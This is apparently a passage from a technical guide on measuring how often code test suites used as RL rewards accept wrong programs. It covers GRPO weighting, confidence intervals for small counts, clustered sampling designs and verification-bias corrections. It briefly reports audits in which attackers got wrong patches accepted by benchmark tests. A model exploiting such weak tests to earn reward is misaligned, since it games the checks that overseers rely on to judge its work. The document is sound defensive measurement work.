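There are qG accepted programs, so the total positive advantage in the group is G√(q(1 − q)). Each accepted program gets the same amount, so the fraction going to wrong programs is simply the group's wrong share. For large groups, q settles at the acceptance rate of the problem. If wᵢ is the wrong share on problem i, and training visits all the problems equally often, then

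GRPO-weighted wrong share = Σ wᵢ√(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / Σ √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

For the running example, the three sets of weights are:

| Problem | Acceptance rate (q) | Wrong share | Weight when pooled | Weight in the problem average | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5.3% | 42.0% | 25% | 13.9% |
| B | 55% | 9.1% | 24.3% | 25% | 31.6% |
| C | 16% | 75% | 7.1% | 25% | 23.3% |
| D | 60% | 0% | 26.5% | 25% | 31.2% |
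| **Overall wrong share** | | | **9.7%** | **22.3%** | **21.1%** |

Wrong programs get 9.7% of the reward but 21.1% of the positive advantage. Most of the difference comes from C, where an accepted program has an advantage of 2.29, compared with 0.23 on A. The GRPO figure is close to the problem average here, but it won't always be, because GRPO gives very little weight to problems with acceptance rates near 0% or 100%.

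The 21.1% is derived, not measured. Its mathematical basis is *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that the GRPO update for one problem is the product of two factors. The first is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of accepted rollouts, and this is the same √(q(1 − q)). The second is the difference between the average directions that favour accepted and rejected programs. It depends on the programs themselves, and the weights above ignore it. The proof also covers only the first update on a fresh batch and omits several features of real training, such as limits on the size of each step. Bay and Yearick confirmed their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 problems with one adjustable number each, not in a language model.

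Group size has a modest effect in this example. At an acceptance rate of 95%, all eight rollouts pass in 66% of groups, which then provide no training signal. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight achieves only 54% of the large-group value at an acceptance rate of 5%. The formula is symmetric, so the same holds for A at 95%. Recalculating all four weights for groups of eight gives a wrong share of 20.3%.

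The training method matters slightly more. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. This changes the weights to q(1 − q) and the wrong share to 18.8%.

Reward and advantage differ most on a problem whose tests accept every program. Each wrong program earns full reward and raises the pooled wrong share, but all the advantages are zero, so these programs don't change the policy.

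## Confidence intervals from few wrong programs

The formulas so far use each problem's true rate, but an audit has to estimate that rate from a sample, often a small one. If a suite accepts 10% of wrong programs and an auditor picks ten at random, there is a 35% chance that the suite accepts none of them and a 26% chance that it accepts at least two. Two auditors could therefore report FPRs of 0% and 20% for the same tests. A confidence interval shows how far an estimate could be from the true rate by chance alone.

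### What a 95% interval claims

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to calculate it. If many auditors each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, a share called the method's coverage. Only a Bayesian interval can be read as having a 95% chance of containing the true rate, and it requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each rate was before the data came in. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often misread confidence intervals this way.

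An interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistaken reference verdicts or a pool that doesn't resemble the policy's own wrong programs.

If a suite accepts x of n wrong programs, the measured FPR is p̂ = x/n, and the textbook 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The square root estimates the sampling error from the measured rate. When the suite accepts no wrong programs, p̂ and the estimated error are both 0, so the interval has no width.

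Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, fails in the same way because a sample of zeros can only yield more zeros. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) compared deliberately faulty checkers for maths answers, tool calls and code with stricter versions. The strict code checker accepted none of the 100 wrong programs in each of ten runs, and Ray reports an FPR of 0.000 with a bootstrap interval from 0.000 to 0.000. However, a single run of 100 independent programs with no acceptances is compatible with an FPR of up to 3.6%. Ray notes that the zero applies only to the generated cases.

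Larger samples don't reliably fix the textbook interval. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates its coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations but drops to 79.2% with 592. This happens because about 15% of samples have exactly one acceptance, and the interval from such a sample just reaches 0.5% at n = 591 but ends slightly below it at n = 592.

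### Three better intervals

**Wilson.** The textbook formula calculates the sampling error from the measured rate. Wilson's method instead considers every possible true rate p, calculates the sampling error that p would produce, and keeps p if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those errors. With z = 1.96, the limits are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

With no acceptances, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84) at 95% confidence. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of checks on whether AI agents have finished a task, found that the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately broken variants, and reports an error rate of at most 1.8%. The test set also had 62 harmless variants. These cannot be false positives, so counting them in n would have made the limit too low, at 1.4%.

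**Clopper–Pearson.** This method uses exact binomial probabilities. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more acceptances would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.025, summed from k = x to n for the lower limit and from k = 0 to x for the upper limit

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If x = 0, the lower limit is 0.

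The **Jeffreys interval** is a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution, which describes an unknown rate between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that set its shape. The prior is Beta(½, ½), and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). Most statistics software can calculate these percentiles.

For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, both are nearly the same as the Agresti–Coull interval, a simpler method that adds about two acceptances and two rejections to the data and then applies the textbook formula. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of language models with 3 to 100 questions, and they also recommend Wilson, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. In their simulations, the textbook interval's coverage was only 92.5% even with 100 questions.

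Both papers describe Clopper–Pearson as too wide for everyday use, but its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate, so it suits someone who has to certify that an FPR is below a limit. Brown and colleagues show that Wilson's coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is near 0.18/n, because a single acceptance then puts the lower limit above the true rate. They also find the Jeffreys upper limit too low when no wrong programs are accepted, and suggest using the Clopper–Pearson limit in that case.

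### No acceptances and the rule of three

If the true FPR is p, the chance that a suite rejects n independent wrong programs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

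The rule gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n.

| Wrong programs, none accepted | One-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Clopper–Pearson upper limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | (300%) | 97.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 60% | 49% |
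| 10 | 26% | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

With only one or four programs, Wilson's limit is lower than even the one-sided bound, so an exact limit is safer there.

To show that an FPR is below 1%, an auditor needs at least 299 wrong programs with none accepted, or 368 by the two-sided limit. A suite with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 299, even though its FPR is below 1%.

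Those numbers also assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. If the true FPR is exactly 1%, any claim of a lower rate is false, and an auditor who tries 299 programs has a 5% chance of making that claim. After a single acceptance, the auditor might extend the sample to 473, where one acceptance also gives a one-sided bound below 1%. Allowing this extension raises the risk of a false claim to 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more. *SIEVE* (2025), a proposal for certifying code datasets, avoids this problem with intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results and whenever sampling stops. These intervals are wider than fixed-sample intervals at any given sample size.

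### Zero out of four in Zhang's audit

The same arithmetic applies to the wrong share, with accepted programs as the sample. Zhang's audit before training drew 16 programs per task, but only those that passed the original tests count towards a task's leakiness. For three tasks across the three models, measured leakiness was zero, but more than half of the reward in training went to programs that failed the larger suite. A measured zero from at most 16 programs doesn't rule out such errors before training, so these results don't show that training created them.

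On those tasks, however, only 1, 4 and 1 of the 16 programs had passed, so the audit had hardly any information about them. Finding no wrong programs among four accepted ones is compatible with a wrong share of up to 0.60, and with only one accepted program the limit rises to 0.98 (Clopper–Pearson limits). Zhang mentions one further task whose wrong share in training exceeded even its upper limit. Each model's audit had more than a hundred tasks with no wrong programs among those accepted, so chance alone could produce a few such misses.

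Using upper limits as estimates makes later calculations too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when several limits are combined. Suppose each of 100 problems has ten wrong programs, and the test suite rejects them all. The one-sided bound on each problem's FPR is 26%, and using it as the estimate for every problem would predict about 260 acceptances per 1,000 wrong programs. But the audit found none in 1,000, which puts the average FPR over these problems below 0.3%.

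### Published figures with their intervals

AlphaCode based its 4% figure on reading one accepted program for each of 50 problems and gave no confidence interval. The first version of Rajan's audit also gave no intervals for its breached-problem rates. The table includes intervals for both.

| Figure | Count | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode's wrong share, final CodeContests | 2 of 50 (4%) | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
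| Rajan's breached-problem rate, SWE-bench Verified | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 15.9% to 41.2% | 17.8% to 42.4% | 16.6% to 43.3% |
| Rajan's breached-problem rate, R2E-Gym | 4 of 16 (25%) | 3.8% to 46.2% | 10.2% to 49.5% | 7.3% to 52.4% |

The final version of CodeContests clearly improves on the raw version, whose 62% has a Wilson interval of 48% to 74%, far above the final version's 1% to 13%. HumanEval's 30% (19% to 44%) is also clearly below APPS's 60% (46% to 72%), although that comparison is still unfair because different numbers of programs were drawn. The difference between 60% for APPS and 62% for raw CodeContests is one program, which is too small to distinguish their tests. The final version's 4% is also not enough to show that its tests are better than a suite with a wrong share of 10%, because its interval includes 10%.

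Rajan's data don't show whether SWE-bench Verified or R2E-Gym has the higher breach rate. In the fairest comparison, one attack per task breached 9 of 49 tasks (18%) in SWE-bench Verified and 4 of 16 (25%) in R2E-Gym. Rajan correctly describes this gap as within sampling variance. But the data don't show that the rates are similar either, because an interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 13 points lower on R2E-Gym to 33 points higher. Rajan also calls the 25% a lower bound, because a stronger attack would breach more tasks. That is true of the 16 tasks tested, but the rate for all of R2E-Gym could still be 10%.

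The later corrections matter about as much as sampling error. The revised count of 11 of 49 gives a Wilson interval of 13% to 36%, and the lowest revised count for R2E-Gym, 2 of 16, gives 3% to 36%. The two attackers' results on SWE-bench Verified still differ clearly. When shown part of the fix, the stronger attacker breached 28 of the same 49 tasks in a typical run, and its interval of 43% to 70% lies entirely above the weaker attacker's.

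Very few programs are enough to detect a large difference between two checkers. In a small test modelled on HumanEval, Ray's faulty checker accepted all 16 wrong programs and the strict checker accepted none. The Clopper–Pearson intervals for their acceptance rates are 79% to 100% and 0% to 21%.

### Borrowing strength across problems

Intervals for single problems are usually too wide to be useful. If a suite accepts none of five wrong programs, its FPR could be as high as 52%. A Bayesian estimate depends on the prior, with an average rate of 14% under a uniform prior and 8% under the Jeffreys prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way when the event has not yet occurred, and recommend using a prior that contains real information.

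An audit of many problems can supply that information, because the other problems show which rates are typical. The usual model, the beta-binomial, assumes that each problem's FPR is drawn at random from the same Beta(a, b) distribution, and that the suite accepts each wrong program on that problem with probability equal to that FPR.

The data from all the problems determine a and b. If problem i has xᵢ acceptances among nᵢ wrong programs, we choose the a and b that maximise

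Σ [log B(a + xᵢ, b + nᵢ − xᵢ) − log B(a, b)]

where B is the beta function, available in standard software. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits success rates on 57 maths problems this way, with 24 short attempts at each. At least some problems need two or more wrong programs. With only one each, the data reveal the average rate but not how much the rates vary.

The updated distribution for one problem, called the posterior, is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and its mean is

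(x + a)/(n + a + b)

The prior therefore works like adding *a* acceptances and *b* rejections to the problem's counts. The estimate stays close to the overall average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), when *n* is small compared with *a* + *b*, and depends mostly on the problem's own data when *n* is large. *DIAG* (2026), a method for choosing maths training questions, uses the same formula to keep small counts from moving the estimate too much, but sets *a* + *b* by hand.

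Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, for an average FPR of 10%. For two problems with five wrong programs each:

| Accepted | Measured FPR | Clopper–Pearson interval | Posterior mean | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% | 5% | 0% to 24% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% | 25% | 5% to 54% |

Here n equals a + b, so each estimate lies halfway between the measured rate and the average. With ten times as much data, the estimate would be 0.9% for 0 of 50 and 37% for 20 of 50.

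The narrower intervals depend on the problems being comparable. If hard problems tend to have higher FPRs, pulling their estimates towards the overall average makes their tests look better than they are, so fitting each difficulty group separately is safer. The intervals also treat a and b as known exactly, which makes them too narrow when the audit covers few problems. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this by putting priors on the average and the spread. In their simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method tested that had the right coverage at every sample size.

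A beta-binomial model also helps when estimating the overall rate, because it accounts for the tendency of programs written for the same problem to pass or fail together. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined a similar case, repeated verdicts from language models used as graders. On one benchmark, intervals from a plain binomial model missed the actual false-acceptance rate in all 21 settings. The beta-binomial intervals were about twelve times as wide and contained the actual rate in 19 of the 21.

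### Why the worst problems look better the second time

Suppose the auditor in this example has 1,000 problems with five wrong programs each, then draws five new wrong programs for every problem and runs the same tests again. The fitted model predicts these averages:

| Accepted in first sample | Problems | FPR in first sample | Average FPR in second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 678 | 0% | 5% |
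| 1 of 5 | 199 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 of 5 | 80 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 of 5 | 31 | 60% | 35% |
| 4 of 5 | 10 | 80% | 45% |
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 100% | 55% |

The last column equals the posterior mean. In the 43 problems with at least three acceptances, the FPR falls from 66% to 38% in the second sample, although the tests are the same. This is regression to the mean. Problems get into this group because of weak tests, bad luck, or both, and only the weak tests carry over to the second sample.

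It can make a useless repair look successful. If someone added worthless tests to those 43 suites and measured the suites on new programs, the measured FPR would drop by 28 points. Running the original and repaired suites on the same new programs avoids this mistake, because both would have an FPR of 38%.

For problems whose tests accepted no wrong programs in the first sample, the acceptance rate rises from 0% to 5% in the second. These problems are so numerous that they account for a third of all false positives in the second sample. Repairing only the problems that had acceptances in the first sample would not remove those false positives.

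### Problems with a rate of exactly zero

One objection to the model is that it gives every problem a positive FPR, even tasks so simple that a few tests catch every mistake the policy makes. For those tasks, an estimate of 5% is too high, even if it is a sensible average. In Zhang's audit of the main model, 143 of 216 tasks had no measured leakiness, and Zhang describes the distribution as zero-inflated.

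The beta distribution can partly accommodate this. With a below 1 it piles up near zero, and the one in the example already puts 23% of problems below an FPR of 1%. A more direct answer is to add a separate mass at zero. In this version, a share π of the problems have an FPR of exactly 0, and the rest follow a beta distribution. If P₀ is the chance that a problem of the second kind shows no acceptances among n wrong programs, then after seeing none,

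chance that the FPR is exactly zero = π / [π + (1 − π)P₀]

Take π = 50%, with the other half of the problems following Beta(1, 4), so the average FPR is still 10%. After 0 of 5, P₀ is 44% and the chance of a zero rate rises from 50% to 69%. A single acceptance rules it out. The two models compare as follows:

| Result | Posterior mean, beta only | Posterior mean, with a mass at zero |
|---|---|---|
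| 0 of 5 | 5% | 3.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 25% | 30% |
| 0 of 50 | 0.9% | 0.13% |

With the extra mass, the model pulls estimates further towards zero for problems where the tests accepted no wrong programs, and less towards the average for problems where they accepted at least one. This is more realistic if many test suites really do catch every mistake the policy makes.

However, the data cannot establish how many are. Ye (2026), *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, studies how often language models solve each problem in a benchmark, and the same mathematics applies to false positives. Counts from a limited number of attempts cannot distinguish a rate of exactly zero from a very small one. They give a useful lower bound on the share of problems with a positive rate, but almost no upper bound if some problems show no successes.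 An estimate of π therefore depends heavily on the distribution of rates assumed for the other problems.

This hardly affects an estimate of exposure, since a rate of one in a million and a rate of zero lead to nearly the same reward for wrong programs. It matters much more for predicting the breached-problem rate after many attempts. If 0.5% of a policy's attempts at a problem are wrong and accepted, there is a 95% chance that ten attempts include no accepted wrong program, and a 99% chance that 1,000 attempts include at least one and so breach the problem.

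## How many problems to sample and how many programs from each

Binomial intervals assume that programs pass or fail independently, but an audit usually collects several programs for each problem, and these tend to pass or fail together. The same tests are run on all of them, so if those tests include no large inputs, every program that breaks only on large inputs will pass. Programs for the same problem also often share a bug.

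In Zhang's samples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failures clustered strongly by problem. On 47 of the 65 problems with any apparent false positive, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. If the failures had been independent, we would expect at most about four such problems.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the verdicts on one problem are. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, describe it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are problems. If fᵢ is the FPR on problem i and f is the average, then

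r = Var(fᵢ) / [f(1 − f)]

At r = 0, every problem has the same FPR, and at r = 1, each suite accepts all or none of its problem's wrong programs. Once one wrong program has passed, the chance that another one for the same problem passes is f + r(1 − f), which is 37% for an FPR of 10% and r = 0.3. In the beta-binomial model, r = 1/(a + b + 1), so the earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = 4.5 has an r of 0.17.

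The number of acceptances among m wrong programs for one problem has a variance made up of m separate variances, each f(1 − f), and m(m − 1) covariances, each r f(1 − f). Independent programs would have only the first part. The ratio of the two totals is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of programs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent programs that would be equally informative. Here are four ways to spend 1,000 wrong programs when the FPR is 10% and r is 0.3:

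| Problems | Programs per problem | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 30.7 | 33 | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 769 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

The first design measures ten suites very well but provides little information about the collection they came from. However large m gets, the programs from one problem never count for more than 1/r independent programs, which is 3.3 here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar case for benchmark questions where r is one third. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

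There is little evidence on r for real verifiers, and the closest measurement comes from maths. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small model to estimate r for the errors of automatic answer checkers. The estimate was 0.53, which makes eight answers worth only about 1.7 independent ones. It ranged from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for answers with square roots. Gupta and Joshi repeat Xin's caution that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. The cause matters for understanding the errors but not for choosing a sample size, because verdicts that agree for any reason are equally redundant. A bigger limitation is that Xin identified errors from rule-based verdicts, without human labels, and did not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so 0.53 is only a rough guide to r for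 a test suite's FPR.

### Balancing problems against programs

One program from each of 1,000 problems gives the smallest standard error in the table, but it may also cost the most. For every new problem, someone has to read the statement and prepare a reference verdict, perhaps by writing stricter tests. Let C be that cost per problem and c the cost of judging one more program. For a fixed budget, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

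(C + cm) × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

Multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. They are (1 − r)C/m, which falls as m grows, and rcm, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best m = √[(C/c) × (1 − r)/r]

Suppose preparing a problem takes 30 minutes and judging a program takes 3. With r = 0.3, the best m is √(10 × 0.7/0.3) = 4.8, or about five programs per problem. With 100 hours to spend and an FPR of 10%, the options compare as follows:

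| Programs per problem | Problems covered | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 154 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 133 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 18 | 3.9 points |

Sampling three to ten programs per problem is nearly as good as sampling five, so a rough guess at r is enough to choose m. The best m would be 9.5 if r were 0.1 and 3.2 if r were 0.5. If a stricter suite already exists and adding a problem takes no more work than adding a program, the best m drops to one or two.

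For an FPR, m counts only wrong programs, so c should include the extra rollouts needed to find them on problems the policy usually solves.

### When the aim is to find weak suites

Deciding which suites to repair is a different task from estimating an average. For the next table, we use the same 1,000 wrong programs and assume that FPRs follow a beta distribution with the same average and r.

| Design | Breached problems found | Chance of missing a suite with an FPR of 10% |
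|---|---|---|
| 10 problems × 100 | 6 | under 0.01% |
| 100 problems × 10 | 36 | 35% |
| 500 problems × 2 | 82 | 81% |

Spreading the programs across many problems still finds the largest number of breached problems, but it leaves the others almost unchecked. Clearing a particular suite requires many wrong programs for its problem, and r does not help determine how many. If a suite has an FPR of 10%, a 95% chance of seeing it accept at least one wrong program requires 29 wrong programs for that problem, or 145,000 for a collection of 5,000 problems.

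Reviewers can save some of this work by stopping once they have confirmed one false positive on a problem. They can then spend the remaining effort on problems where they haven't found any yet.

In Zhang's experiments, the audit before training was large enough to estimate the overall share of false positives but too small to list all the problems affected. Programs written during training revealed apparent false positives on 74 problems where the audit had found none, yet the extra data left the estimated share almost unchanged, at 14.95% and 14.92%.

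### Resampling problems instead of programs

The design effect is useful for planning. Once the data are in, a cluster bootstrap gives an interval without a separate estimate of r:

1. List the problems in the sample, each with its number of wrong programs and its number of acceptances.
2. Draw the same number of problems at random from that list, with replacement. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each problem brings all its programs with it.
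3. Add up the acceptances and the wrong programs over the drawn problems, and divide.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

In the running example, one draw might be A, C, C and D. Its FPR is (5 + 12 + 12 + 0)/(10 + 96 + 96 + 40), or 12.0%. A draw of B, B, D and D gives 5.6%.

Clustered standard errors do the same job with a formula. For a problem with nᵢ wrong programs and xᵢ acceptances, compare xᵢ with the number expected at the overall rate p̂. Apart from a negligible correction, Miller's formula is then

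SE = (1/n) √Σ(xᵢ − nᵢp̂)²

where n is the total number of wrong programs. In the running example the differences are +3.9, −0.6, +1.2 and −4.5, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. The ordinary formula gives 2.3.

On real benchmarks, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1 times the ordinary ones for one reading test and 3.05 times for another, where many questions share a passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates such errors, cites the threefold figure for repeated sampling of the same item. But Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage, so the ratio for repeated attempts at one problem may differ.

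Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap both need a reasonable number of problems. *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* simulated trials with 24 clusters of 25 patients and found that clustered standard errors had better coverage overall than the bootstrap. Medical costs are more skewed than pass-or-fail verdicts, but an audit of two dozen problems should probably report both methods' results.

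### An interval of 24 points from 2,821 programs

In Zhang's audit of apparent false positives, 47.57% of the 2,821 programs were truly wrong. Resampling problems gives an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, about 12 points either side. If the programs were independent, the interval would extend only about 1.8 points either side. Clustering therefore makes the interval 6.5 times as wide. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 43, so the 2,821 programs give about as much precision as 66 independent ones.

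The design effect is so large partly because the programs are spread very unevenly across problems. When problems contribute different numbers of programs, m in the design effect becomes Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ, which gives most weight to the largest clusters. In Zhang's data, about half of the apparent false positives come from just 18 problems, with nearly 80 each.

Zhang's intervals for the other two models are much narrower, at 43.2% to 47.5% and 61.8% to 63.8%. These are 90% intervals based on the variation between five training runs on the same problems. The main model's five runs were just as consistent, with shares from 45.7% to 49.7%, and a 95% interval calculated from them would be about 45.8% to 49.4%. Intervals calculated this way describe how much the share might change if someone repeated the training on the same problems. A reader with a different dataset needs the 24-point interval, because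 it describes how much the share might change on new problems of the same kind.

### Reviewing only the accepted programs

Reviewing a program takes much more work than running it, so reviewing only the programs that earn reward saves effort. Those reviews are enough to estimate the wrong share and to find breached problems, but not to estimate an FPR, a TPR or a solve rate, because all three depend on how many of the rejected programs are correct. An FPR calculated from the reviewed programs alone would be 100%, since every wrong program among them passed.

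Medical researchers call this partial verification. Patients with an abnormal scan usually get a biopsy, and most others don't. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that this makes estimates of sensitivity (the TPR) too high and estimates of specificity (the TNR) too low. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It requires the definitive check on some patients from each group, then scales each group's results up to its full size.

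*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy and 5 of those had the disease. Computed from only the 115 biopsied patients, the TPR is 91% and the FPR is 42%. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to the whole group gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, which lowers the TPR to about 57% and the FPR to 9%.

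For a test suite, let A and R be the numbers of accepted and rejected programs, w the share of reviewed accepted programs that are wrong, and u the share of reviewed rejected programs that are correct. Then

FPR = Aw / [Aw + R(1 − u)]

TPR = A(1 − w) / [A(1 − w) + Ru]

Suppose a policy writes 80,000 programs and the suite accepts half of them. Reviewers find that 10% of a sample of accepted programs are wrong, and that 4 of 200 rejected programs are correct. The FPR is 4,000/(4,000 + 39,200), or 9.3%, and the TPR is 97.8%.

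Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction becomes unstable when reviewers find very few errors among the negative results. In their example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 biopsied with normal scans raises the corrected TPR from 77% to 87%. A test suite's TPR has the same weakness, but its FPR is much less affected. If the reviewers had found 10 correct programs among the 200 instead of none, the TPR would be 94.7% instead of 100%, while the FPR would be 9.5% instead of 9.1%. The FPR changes little because most rejected programs are wrong, so finding a few correct ones hardly changes the number of wrong ones. On problems that the policy nearly always solves, correct programs can make up much of the rejected group, which makes the FPR unstable too.

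The correction also assumes that reviewers choose programs at random within each group. Picking suspicious-looking ones would make w too high. Zhang reviewed every accepted program that failed the larger suite, but that leaves out wrong programs that passed both suites. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to several screening tests. An auditor could apply the same approach here by sorting the programs into four groups by the two suites' verdicts, reviewing a random sample from each, and scaling each sample's results up to the size of its group.

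### A plan for 5,000 problems

Suppose a team has 5,000 problems and wants to estimate, to within 3 percentage points, what share of the reward would go to wrong programs. The team also wants to know which test suites to repair. As before, reviewing takes 30 minutes per problem and 3 minutes per program.

1. **Run the existing tests.** Draw 16 rollouts for each problem from the policy and run them. This takes 80,000 runs and no reviewers. Say that 40,000 pass.
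2. **Choose problems in proportion to their accepted programs.** A problem with 16 passing rollouts should be twice as likely to be chosen as one with eight. Review five accepted programs from each chosen problem, picked at random. The plain average of the results then estimates the pooled wrong share without any weighting. If fewer than five rollouts passed, draw more until five have.
3. **Treat the first 100 problems as a pilot.** Use them to estimate the wrong share and r, which is now the correlation among accepted programs. A smaller pilot is risky. For one type of answer, Xin's estimate of r was 0.0 with 29 groups and 0.66 with 243, and Xin recommends at least 100. Even then the estimate may not have settled, since *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that nobody knows at what point in a trial it becomes stable.
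4. **Set the final number of problems.** An interval of 3 points either side needs a standard error of 1.53 points. The number of problems is w(1 − w)[1 + (m − 1)r] / (m × SE²). If the pilot gives w = 10% and r = 0.3, that comes to about 170 problems, 850 programs and 128 hours, including the pilot. If r is 0.5, the team needs about 230 problems. It is safer to plan for the higher value, because an underestimate of r can leave a study badly short of data, as *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* warns.
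5. **Review 200 rejected programs, picked at random from all 40,000.** This step is only necessary if the team also wants the FPR and TPR. It should be quicker per program, because the reviewer mainly has to judge whether the failed test was fair.
6. **Calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap.** Resample the 170 problems, keeping each one's five programs together.
7. **Look for weak suites separately.** Generate extra tests for all 5,000 problems and run them on the 40,000 accepted programs. Where programs fail the new tests, review them one at a time until one proves to be wrong, starting with the problems that have the most failures. Keep these results out of the average, because the team chose the programs for looking wrong.

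If the team can run more rollouts after step 7, it should start with the problems where it found no wrong programs among those accepted and where the tests accepted the fewest programs, because the evidence there is weakest.

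## Whether overall error rates predict the outcome of training

An audit like the one above gives a team a TPR, an FPR and a wrong share for its test suites. The team also wants to know how a model trained on those suites will turn out. The best-supported attempt to answer that with one number uses Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones has a negative J. In the running example, where the tests accept every correct program, J is 0.5 on A, 0.9 on B, 0.875 on C and 1 on D.

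### How J enters the GRPO update

Rad and colleagues derive the role of J from the advantage formula. Let s be the policy's solve rate on a problem and q the share of its rollouts that the verifier accepts:

q = s TPR + (1 − s) FPR

As in the earlier calculation of GRPO weights, an accepted program in a large group has an advantage of (1 − q)/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the rewards, and a rejected one has −q/σ. The verifier accepts a correct program with probability TPR, so the average advantage of a correct program is

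[TPR(1 − q) − (1 − TPR)q] / σ = (TPR − q)/σ

The same steps give (FPR − q)/σ for a wrong program. Subtracting one from the other removes q from the numerator:

advantage gap between correct and wrong programs = (TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

On problem C, q is 16% and σ is 0.367. Correct programs have an average advantage of +2.29 and wrong ones −0.10, so the gap is 2.39.

Because σ is positive, the sign of J sets the direction of learning. When J is positive, GRPO moves probability from wrong programs to correct ones. When J is zero, it favors neither on average, and when J is negative, it makes wrong programs more common.

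In the model that Rad and colleagues build on this result, the share of wrong programs shrinks at a rate proportional to (J/σ)[s(1 − s)]². With any positive J, wrong programs therefore eventually disappear, as long as the policy sometimes writes a correct one. A lower J only slows this, and they estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

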